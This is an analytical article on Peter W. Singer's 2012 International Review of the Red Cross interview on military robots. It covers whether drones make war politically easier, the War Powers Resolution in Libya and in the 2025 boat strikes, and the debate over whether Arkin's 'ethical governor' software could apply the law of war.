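# Peter W. Singer's 2012 interview on military robots in the International Review of the Red Cross

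## The 2012 interview and the debate it entered

Military robots are aircraft, vehicles and weapons that work with nobody on board. In 2012 the best known were American drones such as the Predator, which crews flew by remote control from thousands of miles away. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers were already arguing about machines that might choose their own targets. On 29 April of that year, three staff members of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization from which the Geneva Conventions grew, met Peter W. Singer in Washington. They wanted to know how such machines would affect war and the law that restrains it. At the time, Singer directed the 21st Century Defense Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

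*Interview with Peter W. Singer* (2012) is by Vincent Bernard, then editor-in-chief of the ICRC's journal, the International Review of the Red Cross; Mariya Nikolova, an editorial assistant there; and Mark Silverman, who headed the ICRC's public and congressional affairs in Washington. It fills pages 467 to 481 of issue 886, *New technologies and warfare*. The issue is dated Summer 2012, but Cambridge University Press did not put the interview online until 6 March 2013, and the copyright is also from 2013. When Singer says "today", he means the spring of 2012.

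### Singer and *Wired for War*

Singer came to robots after studying two subjects that experts had told him were not real. While in Bosnia with a United Nations research team, he came across an American private military contractor, a type of company that the academic study of war did not cover at the time. When he proposed a dissertation on the subject, a Harvard professor advised him to quit graduate school and become a screenwriter. The dissertation became *Corporate Warriors*. His research on such companies then led him to a war in West Africa, where a government had hired a firm to serve as its army against rebels who were mostly abducted children. This work became *Children at War*, and again a professor told him that she did not believe child soldiers existed.

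The third book was Singer's *Wired for War* (2009). When he presented it that February at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, he said that no foundation had wanted anything to do with it. He had interviewed robot scientists and the science fiction authors who inspired them, pilots who flew drones over Iraq from Nevada, four-star generals, Iraqi insurgents, and staff of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. He said the American military had gone into Iraq with a handful of drones and no ground robots, and now had 5,300 drones and 12,000 ground robots. Another 43 countries were working on military robotics.

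Those counts are good evidence that robots were no longer science fiction. His forecasts were less rigorous. He told the same audience that computing power doubles every two years, and that robots would therefore be a billion times more powerful within 25 years. Doubling every two years for 25 years gives an increase of about 5,800 times.

Much of what he told the ICRC in 2012 was already in that talk, including his worry that robots make war politically easier, his remark that a computer cannot tell a grandmother in a wheelchair from a tank, and his closing question of whether machines or people are wired for war. By 2012 he had new evidence, especially the American air campaign in Libya the year before. He also had a different audience. The journal's readers were the humanitarians who, he complained, had not been ready to talk about the Predator when he visited their offices four years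 earlier.

### What makes a technology revolutionary

When asked what robots change in war, Singer first defined "revolutionary technology", a term he said defense officials like to use but often misunderstand. Gunpowder, the steam engine and the atomic bomb were revolutionary, he said, because they forced people to face questions that nobody had imagined a generation earlier.

Some of these questions concern what is possible. Singer had recently spoken with a two-star general who could watch a battlefield up close through a plane flown from 7,000 miles away, an ability the general had never imagined as a young officer. Other questions concern what is proper, such as when a commander who can see that much from that far should use force, and under what rules. An aid organization that watches an atrocity through a drone has a similar problem. It may have a duty to respond, and keeping its own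 staff out of danger may lead it to value the lives on the ground less.

Singer stressed that this definition does not imply that the technology makes war shorter or cleaner. He called the belief that it does the "silver-bullet" view. Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary, had talked of computer networks lifting the fog of war. The poet John Donne had preached in 1621 that cannons would end wars sooner and with less bloodshed. Singer found the same hope among humanitarians, some of whom thought that drones over Sudan or Syria would stop war crimes there. He replied that the world already knew about the crimes and that a drone would provide a slightly better picture of them.

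Singer had asked people in the field what robotics most resembled, and he reported three answers. Engineers compared it to the horseless carriage of 1910. Both "horseless" and "unmanned" describe a thing by what it lacks, which suggests that people have not yet worked out what it is. Singer added that there were no traffic laws before the car, though this is true only of laws written for motor traffic. Others, among them Bill Gates of Microsoft, compared robotics to the computer around 1980, which was bulky, had few functions and was sold mainly to the military. Hardly anyone then foresaw cyber warfare or the threat to personal privacy. Some scientists worried about a third parallel, with the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Nuclear physics drew the best minds of its day, as robotics and artificial intelligence were now doing. Many of the people who built the bomb went on to found the arms control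 movement, but by then it was too late to prevent the bomb's creation.

These comparisons do not all support the same conclusion. The rules for motor traffic arrived after the car and have worked tolerably well, so the comparison with the carriage gives no particular reason to hurry, while the comparison with the bomb does. But the bomb is also the weakest match because, as Singer himself had pointed out in 2009, building one takes a huge industrial complex, while a hobbyist could put together a simple surveillance drone for about $1,000. Any plan to control robots by the methods of nuclear arms control would have to deal with that difference. All three comparisons are also with inventions that changed the world, and nobody Singer quotes compared robots with one that disappointed. Still, his argument depends only on robots already raising new questions, not on their being as important as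 gunpowder, and the general with his distant plane is a fair example of such a question.

### The rules a robot would have to follow

Many questions about what is proper in war are legal questions. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties fight, while other law governs whether a state may go to war at all. The ICRC's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) names distinction, proportionality and precautions as the basic rules for military operations. States wrote these rules into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, and they also bind as customary law in both civil wars and wars between states.

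Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage. Whether a person may be attacked can depend on what they are doing at that moment. As the ICRC explains in its online casebook, civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. For example, a farmer may be attacked while firing a rocket but not while farming. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian under the Protocol.

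Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander has to make that judgment beforehand, and the treaty provides no formula for weighing dead civilians against destroyed tanks. Jason Wright, a US Army lawyer who wrote about proportionality in the same issue of the International Review of the Red Cross, recalled asking a panel in 2007 whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" means. The panelists were a legal planner from the Israeli military, a legal adviser from the ICRC and an American commentator. Their answers ranged from harm that would "shock the conscience" to harm that was merely "unreasonable". Wright concluded that nobody can define the term, and proposed a procedure for commanders to follow instead.

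The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and tactics that minimize harm to civilians.

Article 36 of the Protocol applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances, a check known as an Article 36 review. The United States, whose drones are Singer's main subject, has not ratified the Protocol but accepts most of its provisions as customary law.

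How these rules apply to a robot depends on whether a person decides to fire. An unmanned system such as the Predator is remotely piloted, so a person has to activate, aim and fire the weapon. The ICRC (2011) said in a report to governments that responsibility for obeying the law therefore clearly stays with that person and with the side he or she fights for. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

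That is the usual meaning now, but in 2012 the terminology was not yet settled. The ICRC's 2011 report used "automated" for sentry guns that fire unless an intruder gives the right password, and for munitions that search for and attack a tank on their own. It used "autonomous" only for systems that learn or adapt as circumstances change. When the ICRC wrote that nobody had yet turned autonomous systems into weapons, it meant only systems of this second kind, and several weapons that would count as autonomous today were already in service.

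### The argument before 2012

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) posed a question that many later writers took up. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, acting for reasons of its own and not because of a malfunction, and he asked whom a court should try. Sparrow argued that the more a machine acts on its own reasons and learns from experience, the less fair it is to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it out, and that it is hard to see what holding the machine itself responsible could amount to. Because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. He granted that having a human approve every shot avoids the problem for the time being, but he expected military pressure for speed to remove the human.

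Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, based his argument on how soldiers actually behave. He hypothesized that intelligent robots could behave more ethically in battle than humans currently do, a claim from a 2008 newspaper interview that was repeated in publicity for his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. His 2010 paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* added that such a robot could reduce civilian casualties even if it remained imperfect. His design included an "ethical governor", software meant to block unlawful attacks. The summary of his 117-page technical report, which Schneier reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), describes the work as "very preliminary".

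Others wanted governments to act. In September 2009 Sparrow, the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the philosopher Peter Asaro and the roboticist Noel Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield, England. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), only a few lines long, calls for urgent international discussion of arms control for military robots, including a ban on autonomous weapons and limits on the range and armament of remotely controlled ones. The first danger it lists is that robots would lower the threshold of armed conflict, which was also Singer's main worry. At a workshop with a larger group in Berlin in October 2010, a majority of the experts voted for a longer statement on the same lines, but others disputed both its wording and the ethics behind it.

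The ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, addressed the subject in September 2011, when he opened a conference of lawyers in San Remo, Italy. His speech appears with the closing remarks of Philip Spoerri, the ICRC's director for international law, in Kellenberger and Spoerri's *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies* (2012). Kellenberger had no doubt that existing law covers every new weapon, but he doubted whether its rules are clear enough for machines that their drafters did not have in mind. Drones, he said, might let an attacker watch longer and strike more precisely, and a commander might even have a duty to consider using them where they would spare civilians. But he also cited studies showing that distance from an enemy makes targeting easier and abuse more likely. He thought it unclear how an automated sentry gun would tell a wounded soldier from an able one,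 or weigh civilian losses at all. He called developing a truly autonomous weapon that obeyed the law "a monumental programming challenge that may well prove impossible".

Spoerri answered the worry about responsibility by saying that some human being always switches the robot on, and that this person, along with the party to the conflict, is responsible for the decision. This gives a court somebody to try, but it does not fully answer Sparrow, who had asked whether it would be just to convict that person for something he or she could not have predicted.

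### The issue, and what Singer left out

In his editorial, Bernard explained why the ICRC had devoted a whole issue to the subject. States were handing more tasks to machines, weapons were gaining precision, endurance and reach, and attackers could now achieve large effects with little physical force, as in a cyberattack. Some of these developments might spare lives, and some could help expose war crimes. But certain features of the new technologies made it harder to judge whether an attack was lawful, and handing tasks to machines could make it harder to determine who was responsible for a violation. Bernard also argued that states could change the law in time, since they had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any appeared on a battlefield.

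The International Review of the Red Cross lists twenty articles in the issue, most of them not about robots. Contributors wrote about cyber operations, nanotechnology, non-lethal weapons, satellite images as evidence of war crimes, and the laws of war in video games. Alan Backstrom and Ian Henderson explained how engineers and lawyers can carry out Article 36 reviews, and Stuart Casey-Maslen examined the legality of drone strikes. Asaro argued for a ban on autonomous weapons, and Sharkey disputed the idea that they are inevitable. Bernard put Singer's interview first to set out the terms of the debate.

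Singer presented the debate rather selectively. He proposed that scientists, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists start talking to one another sooner. He did not propose a ban or a treaty, although a campaign for one already had its founding documents. He never mentioned Article 36, the one existing rule that obliges states to examine a weapon before they use it, and he did not discuss Sparrow's question of who is responsible for a crime committed by a machine. Most of his examples, from Pakistan to Libya, were of remotely piloted aircraft. He said increasingly autonomous systems were coming, but he discussed them at length only when the interviewers asked whether robots could behave ethically. Much of that answer concerned software that he said did not exist.

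## Whether robots make it easier to go to war

Singer's main worry about remotely piloted aircraft was their effect on politics in the country that flies them. In *Interview with Peter W. Singer*, he described how American citizens used to be more involved in their country's wars. The United States, like most democracies, no longer had conscription. Congress had last declared war in 1942, on the minor Axis powers. During the Second World War Americans bought more than $180 billion in war bonds, and anyone who raised over $200,000 could name a ship. In the decade of war before 2012 they bought none, and the richest received a tax cut instead of paying a war tax. The prospect of sending somebody's son or daughter into danger still restrained politicians, but unmanned aircraft remove that restraint too. Singer said the barriers to war were already coming down and the new technology "may take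 those barriers to the ground".

Singer also argued that drones change how leaders think about war. People in a democracy used to understand war as involving both danger to their own soldiers and destruction on a battlefield. Drones allow the destruction without the danger, and Singer thought that leaders who no longer risk their own soldiers stop treating the destruction as war. He put the United States' air strikes in Pakistan, which numbered more than 350, at about eight times the size of the opening round of the Kosovo war, yet nobody called the campaign a war and Congress had not voted on it.

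In *Do Drones Undermine Democracy?*, an op-ed published three months before the interview, Singer (2012) compared those strikes with the Navy SEAL raid into Pakistan. One of President Obama's advisers called the decision to send in the SEALs for 40 minutes the gutsiest by any recent president, but hardly anyone discussed the decision to bomb the same country 300 times. Singer supported most of the strikes but objected to how the United States had come to authorize them.

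### Armed groups and cyberattacks

The interviewers asked whether this applied to armed groups. Singer replied that the barriers were falling for them as well, and that the technology did not have to be advanced. He said a child could learn to use an AK-47 in half an hour and then have the firepower of a Napoleonic regiment. Militants, criminals, self-appointed border patrols, journalists and real estate agents were already using robots, and an iPhone app could steer a small drone. This is a separate argument, because armed groups have no legislature to bypass. The barriers that fall for them are the money and skill an attack requires.

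Drones have spread much as Singer expected. He counted close to 50 other countries with the technology in January 2012. Dizikes (2025), in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, puts the number with access to military drones at about 100. Fewer countries have armed drones. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, date them to 2001 in the United States, 2004 in Israel and 2008 in Britain. Fifteen more countries had acquired them by 2016, and more than half of those fifteen had used them in strikes. Iran, Turkey and China now make drones and supply them to other states and to armed groups.

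Singer was more cautious about cyberattacks. He agreed that states could carry out digital sabotage without thinking of it as war, because it doesn't endanger their own people or because it happens too fast or too slowly to look like fighting. But he thought talk of cyberterrorism was mostly hype. The makers of Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked an Iranian nuclear facility, designed it for specific Siemens equipment at that site. They needed spies and engineers as well as programmers, so a pair of teenagers or a terrorist cell in a Hamburg apartment could not carry out such an operation.

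### Libya, March to October 2011

Singer thought the air campaign in Libya mattered more than the one in Pakistan because the US military fought it openly, under a law meant to control such operations, the War Powers Resolution of 1973. The law requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to end the hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorizes them.

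American forces went into action in March 2011, and Obama reported to Congress. On 4 April the United States handed command to NATO and took a supporting role. American drones joined the campaign on 23 April. Congress had not authorized the operation when the 60 days ran out on 20 May. The administration sent Congress its legal explanation on 15 June, and on 28 June Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended it before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The last air strike, on 20 October, hit Muammar Gaddafi's convoy and led to his death.

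Singer told the ICRC that American drones carried out 146 strikes after the 60-day deadline. His op-ed gives the same figure, "at least 146", but counts from 23 April, four weeks before the deadline. If the op-ed is right, some of those strikes came earlier, about 22 of them if the pace was even. The error would matter little to his argument, because well over a hundred strikes would still have come after the deadline.

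Singer's account of the drones' role is a bigger problem. He said in the interview that the operation had shifted to unmanned systems by the deadline, but Koh testified that Americans were still flying planes over Libya and receiving danger pay. The op-ed also calls drones critical to "initiating" the operation without Congress. The United States had been at war in Libya for a month before the drones arrived, so they cannot explain how the intervention began.

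Singer also simplified the administration's legal position. As he paraphrased it in the interview, the president needed no authorization because American servicemen were no longer at risk. His op-ed had quoted the White House more exactly, as saying that the operation did not involve "U.S. ground troops, U.S. casualties or a serious threat thereof". The argument that Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, put to the senators was longer. The statute does not define "hostilities", so Koh turned to a 1975 letter in which government lawyers had described them as situations where American units are "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". He then relied on four features of the Libyan operation:

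- The mission was limited. American forces supported a NATO operation that the UN Security Council had authorized.
- The exposure of American forces was limited. There had been no casualties and no sustained fighting with Libyan forces.
- The risk of escalation was limited, mainly because there were no ground troops.
- The military means were limited. The United States mostly provided intelligence and refueling, along with attacks on air defenses and Predator strikes on particular targets.

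Koh said his conclusion might have been different if any one of these four factors had been missing or present to a different degree. Singer reduced the four to one, but he was right about the direction of the argument, because the points about exposure and escalation both depend on keeping Americans out of reach. Drone strikes also usually fall outside the 1975 definition, which requires an exchange of fire, because their targets usually cannot shoot back at the crew.

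But the precedents Koh cited also count against Singer's argument, because presidents were getting around the law long before they had armed drones. Earlier administrations had declined to apply the 60-day rule in Lebanon and Grenada in 1983 and in Somalia in 1993, and American troops died in all three places.

Congress was divided over Koh's argument. On 1 June John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, had said that the administration was complying with the law, and leading Democrats agreed. According to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, Boehner later warned Obama that the operation would break the law unless Congress authorized it. The committee that had heard Koh approved a text declaring that the operations in Libya, including drone strikes, were hostilities. Obama had also overridden the Justice Department's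 Office of Legal Counsel, which normally settles such questions for the executive. Congress still did not stop the operation.

### Objections to the op-ed

Singer's op-ed drew replies within days. Joshua Foust wrote in *The Atlantic* that people should criticize Congress rather than "remote-controlled airplanes", because Congress had given the president authority over lethal operations and drones were only one way of using it. A blogger writing as Starbuck saw little difference between drone strikes and the "Tomahawk diplomacy" of the 1990s, when the United States fired cruise missiles at its enemies from a safe distance.

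The comparison with cruise missiles broadens Singer's argument but doesn't refute it, and he had included cyberweapons himself. The comparison also overlooks a legal difference. As Just Security notes, the Clinton administration reported its 1998 Tomahawk strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan to Congress as hostilities, even though they put almost no Americans at risk. But a volley of missiles is over within a day, so it never reaches the 60-day limit. Drones can circle over a country for days at a time, which makes it easier to keep up a low-risk campaign for months.

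The political scientist Charli Carpenter quoted both critics in Duck of Minerva's *Bad Predator?* (2012), a blog post that appeared two days after the op-ed. She agreed with Singer that the law no longer fitted the way the country fought. But she found five causal claims in his argument, all of them plausible and none of them tested:

- Stand-off weapons make armed conflict easier and therefore more likely. Carpenter wanted evidence that countries with such weapons get into more armed disputes, other things being equal.
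- Stand-off weapons blur civilian and military roles. The CIA's drones do, but so do the private military firms that Singer had studied earlier.
- Stand-off weapons lead democratic leaders to bypass public debate. Carpenter asked whether the technology causes this or only makes an old trend more obvious.
- Democratic debate makes armed conflict less likely. She thought this simplistic at best.
- Danger to their own citizens makes voters and leaders more reluctant to start wars. Carpenter had doubts, since war had historically declined along with conscription.

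Singer's argument depends on most of these claims being true. If debate does not prevent wars, for example, then bypassing it may be bad for democracy without causing more fighting.

### Surveys of the public

Researchers have mostly tested the claim about danger, because they can describe an attack to people and vary who is at risk. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, recruited more than 3,000 Americans online and gave each a mock news story about a planned attack in Yemen. The attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Its purpose was to fight terrorists, restrain a hostile state, stop mass killing or protect a government from its internal enemies. About 300 people read each of the 12 versions. The drone stories stated that no American personnel would be at risk.

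Readers favored drones over ground troops for every purpose, and over piloted aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killing. But the differences were small. Average support in every version was between "somewhat disapprove" and "somewhat approve", and drones made about as much difference as the reader's sex. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones might decide the outcome if the public were closely divided, but that Singer's prediction about democratic accountability was "probably too strong". They also pointed out that elected officials, not the public, decide whether to go to war.

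Even this small effect may come partly from the design of the experiment. A government might choose drones because a conflict is especially dangerous for ground troops, so people who read about a drone strike may imagine a different conflict from people who read about an invasion. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) reports three new experiments in which the weather determined the choice of weapon. Support was then no higher for drones than for ground troops.

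Alparone and colleagues studied the question in Europe in 2022, with 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. They adapted Walsh and Schulzke's story about terrorists in Yemen and asked people to rate their support from 1 to 7. Support averaged 3.77 for using paratroopers and 4.00 for using drones, a difference they describe as small and potentially negligible. Most of it came from Poland, and there was no significant difference in Germany. Reminding people that drones put none of their country's own soldiers at risk raised the average only to 4.06. Perhaps people had already understood this, but the result fits poorly with the theory that soldiers' safety is what wins support. Reminding people that drone strikes have often killed civilians lowered support by more than a point.

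Surveys that use terrorists as the target could exaggerate support for force. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* raises this problem and describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The type of enemy made no significant difference. The experiment concerned autonomous weapons, so it is only indirect evidence about drones.

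### Decisions by officials and officers

Voters do not order strikes, so the views of officials matter more. In *Wargame of Drones*, MIT political scientist Lin-Greenberg (2022) cites earlier research in which US presidents and national security officials were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft, which supports Singer's argument. He then asked what happens once an enemy shoots down a drone.

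He ran seven wargames with 28 players who had military experience. In each, a fictional country called Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft, and the team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. None of the four teams that lost a Predator drone proposed a military strike, while all three teams that lost a crewed plane and its four-person crew did. One of the drone teams agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator". A survey of 158 American officers had similar results.

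Seven games are too few to support statistical conclusions, but similar incidents have happened in real life. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia ignored it. When Turkey downed a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) brings the two findings together. He told Dizikes that drones increase "the range of situations in which leaders are willing to deploy military force", but that the resulting confrontations do not necessarily escalate. He calls the temptation a moral hazard because leaders who think force carries little risk may use it more often. Lin-Greenberg shares Singer's expectation that drones will make force more common, but Singer did not consider that having no pilot aboard might also make it easier for both sides to back down. This restraint depends on the other side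 losing only a machine or being able to retaliate, however, and it does not protect people on the ground who cannot.

### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 the US military began attacking boats in the Caribbean, and later in the Pacific, killing people the Trump administration accused of smuggling drugs. The White House reported the first strike to Congress on 4 September, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out on 3 November. By then the military had killed 65 people in 15 strikes.

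Shortly before the deadline, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, T. Elliot Gaiser, told lawmakers that the strikes did not amount to hostilities. Fouda, in *Trump administration says War Powers Resolution does not apply to boat strikes*, quotes an unnamed senior official who said this was because the strikes were "conducted largely by unmanned aerial vehicles" launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American.

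This is almost exactly the argument that Singer had attributed, too simply, to the Obama administration. Koh had relied on four factors, whereas the 2025 argument, as officials described it, relied only on the safety of American personnel. The 2025 operation also had neither a NATO command nor a UN mandate. The Trump administration did not explicitly cite Libya. It also maintained that the United States was in an armed conflict with the smugglers, although the House committee behind the 1973 law had chosen the word "hostilities" because it was somewhat broader than "armed conflict".

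Singer's theory has two mechanisms, one working through public opinion and the other through law, and the legal one is much better documented. If drones made war easier mainly through public opinion, people should be clearly more willing to support an attack when their own soldiers are safe, but the surveys show a small effect or none. On the legal side, two administrations of different parties, 14 years apart, have argued that a law requiring the consent of Congress did not apply, partly or wholly because Americans were not in danger, and neither had to persuade the public.

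But the legal argument has so far helped presidents continue operations more than begin them. In both 2011 and 2025, the administration reported to Congress under the War Powers Resolution, then waited until around the time the 60-day limit expired to explain why it did not apply. The argument also does not depend on drones, since the crew of a smuggler's boat could hardly threaten a high-flying piloted jet. A president may also offer no legal argument. When Trump went to war with Iran in 2026, Just Security noted at the outset that the administration had given no legal justification.

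That supports Foust's view that the main problem is Congress. In 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution to stop the boat strikes. Senior House Democrats proposed another in September 2026 (*Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution*, 2026). On 30 November the military carried out its 73rd disclosed strike, bringing the death toll to at least 246, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The next day Bert, a retired Coast Guard admiral, argued in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026) that a united Congress could end the campaign through the annual defense authorization act.

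Congress has rejected the executive's reading of the law before. Friends Committee on National Legislation's *Efforts to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* (2026) cites a 2020 resolution, vetoed by Trump, in which Congress counted the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani as hostilities. Just Security calls for Congress to define "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution itself. In January 2012, nearly seven months after Koh's testimony, Carpenter had suggested updating that law.

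## Whether a machine can apply the law of war

In *Interview with Peter W. Singer*, the interviewers asked whether robots could behave ethically, and Singer began with two ways they might help. He repeated a story an American officer had told him about Iraq. A soldier guarding a captured insurgent in an alley looked up and down the street, saw nobody, and kicked the man in the head. The soldier had forgotten the drone overhead. Everyone in the command center saw the kick and turned to look at the commander, who punished the soldier.

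Singer's other example was the search of a house. Soldiers who burst into a room have milliseconds to decide whether a man is holding an AK-47 or a camera, and they know that a wrong guess may kill them. A robot can wait, because if the people inside shoot first, they only damage a machine.

Neither example requires a machine that makes its own decisions, and neither does the story Singer told in reply to people who say that drones cannot take prisoners. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Navy used the Pioneer, a small propeller drone, to find targets for a battleship's 16-inch guns. Iraqi soldiers worked out that shelling came after the drone appeared. The next time it flew over, a group of them took off their uniforms and waved white T-shirts. Singer called this the first time in history that people had surrendered to a robot, but a crew was watching through the camera and could understand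 what the white T-shirts meant. With more autonomous systems, he said, the human decision would come days, weeks or even years before the battle, when somebody writes the program.

### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Arkin thought such a program could work, and he compared it with real soldiers, who often break the law. His 2010 paper drew on a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10 percent admitted to mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property, and 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five percent of the soldiers and 60 percent of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Angry soldiers were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

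Arkin gave six reasons why robots might do better:

- A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
- Its sensors may eventually observe a battlefield better than people can, for example with radar that penetrates walls.
- It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgment.
- It need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to ignore whatever contradicts their beliefs. Arkin thought this had contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship USS Vincennes in 1988.
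- It can combine information from more sources before it fires.
- It can report crimes by the soldiers around it, and its presence may deter them.

The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall short of the law, but it cannot show that robots would do better. Arkin admitted it was too early to tell. The "daunting problems" he listed included translating treaties into a form a machine can use, telling combatants from noncombatants, and making clear who is responsible for what the robot does.

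### How the ethical governor works

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, set out the design of the governor. Its name comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. When the robot proposes to fire, the governor goes through these steps:

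1. It gathers evidence. The robot's perception system labels each possible target, for instance as a combatant or noncombatant, and attaches a degree of certainty. The governor adds the mission map and outside intelligence, and turns all of this into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It loads the rules. Each rule is a logical formula that either forbids or requires an attack. Rules from the law of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them takes special "two-key" permission. The rules of engagement for the particular mission go into short-term memory.
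3. It checks the prohibitions. If even one applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.
4. It checks the obligations. The robot may fire only if at least one rule requires it to, such as an order to engage enemy convoys.
5. It estimates the harm. The governor tries different weapons and release points, predicts the casualties and the damage to buildings, and looks for the least harmful combination that would still destroy the target. A table gives the civilian harm it may accept at each of five levels of military necessity. At level 1 it may accept none, and at level 5 it may accept even a high degree.
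6. It permits the attack if some combination passes every test, and otherwise blocks it.

Arkin's group tried this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries counted as cultural property. In the other, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor permitted the attack after calculating a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings, though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

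### Was it "vapourware"?

Singer told the interviewers to ask to see the design of the ethical governor. He called it "vapourware" and said that it "literally does not exist". He was wrong, because Arkin's group had published the design and simulation results three years earlier. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) had also reported a prototype "responsibility advisor" for use before a mission.

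But the prototype was a long way from a weapon. Georgia Tech's *Ethical Guide for Robot Warriors in the Works* (2009) described Arkin as "in the first stages" of developing the governor. The weapon data and the table of acceptable harm were hypothetical. More importantly, the governor relied on other software to recognize the target, and Arkin and colleagues called accurate recognition "a major assumption of this research". By the time of Singer's 2012 interview, engineers had a program that could check rules but no robot that could reliably supply it with the facts.

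The roboticist Noel Sharkey made this criticism more precisely in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, in the same issue of the journal. He called the governor a "back-end system" that depended entirely on information from systems nobody had yet developed. He also wrote that it had no inference engine, overlooking the logic interpreter in the 2009 prototype.

### Singer's hard cases

Singer argued that software would fail even if it correctly implemented the Geneva Conventions, because the Conventions do not give a yes or no in every situation, and because some fighters know the law and deliberately break it to gain an advantage, a practice he called "lawfare". He asked what the software would do about a tank carrying out ethnic cleansing with children riding on top, an ambulance carrying munitions as well as the wounded, or a farmer who fires rockets at a city because militants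 will kill him if he refuses. He said all of these had happened in recent conflicts.

The same was true of the case of a sniper in Somalia who fired with two women sitting in front of him and four children lying on top of him. Under the principle of distinction, soldiers may aim at the sniper but not at the women or children. But as Eve Massingham explained in the International Review of the Red Cross, attackers may still strike a lawful target surrounded by civilians, subject to proportionality and precautions.

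Six civilians may die in this case. The advantage of killing the sniper is small if he is shooting only at a robot and much larger if he has trapped a platoon. The attackers must also consider other ways of stopping him. Massingham thought human shields were perhaps the best example of a situation that calls for non-lethal weapons, if these could drive the shields away.

The ethical governor would produce an answer here by predicting the casualties and looking up the limit in its table. But somebody would have decided beforehand how important the target was and how many deaths its importance justified, without knowing about these women and children. That is a serious objection to the software, but it doesn't show that a robot would do worse than a soldier. Singer said that lawyers could argue over such cases for hours, and a soldier under fire has seconds. Singer's hard cases show that software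 wouldn't solve the dilemmas of war, but Arkin had claimed only that robots could do better than soldiers.

Singer's other well-known case came from a conversation with US Marines about a ground robot that carries a machine gun. They agreed that the most effective defense against it was a six-year-old with a can of spray paint. The robot would have to either shoot the child or let the child defeat it by painting over its cameras.

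Whether the child is a lawful target depends on whether he or she is taking a direct part in hostilities. Peter Asaro summarized the ICRC's three conditions for this in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross. The act must be likely to cause military harm or to hurt protected people, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other. Blinding an armed robot probably meets the conditions on harm and causation. Its purpose is harder to judge, because a child sent by militants and a child playing a prank would look the same to the robot. Even if the act meets all three conditions, under the ICRC's guidance the force used in response must still comply with the rest of the law.

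The law requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so a robot programmed to be cautious would not stop the child from painting its cameras. Nobody would die, which is the advantage Singer had granted robots in the house search. One of the Marines suggested adding a taser. Singer called this a fairly humanitarian answer, but pointed out that the army would be spending millions of dollars to counter a 50-cent can of paint, and that a video of a robot tasering a six-year-old would go viral. Massingham noted a legal problem that Singer did not mention. Soldiers may not direct even non-lethal attacks at civilians who are not taking part in the fighting, so the robot would still have to determine what the child was doing.

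The case is therefore more a military weakness than a failure of the law. Enemies can easily defeat a robot that obeys the law, and an army that keeps losing robots to children may be tempted to relax the rules its robots follow.

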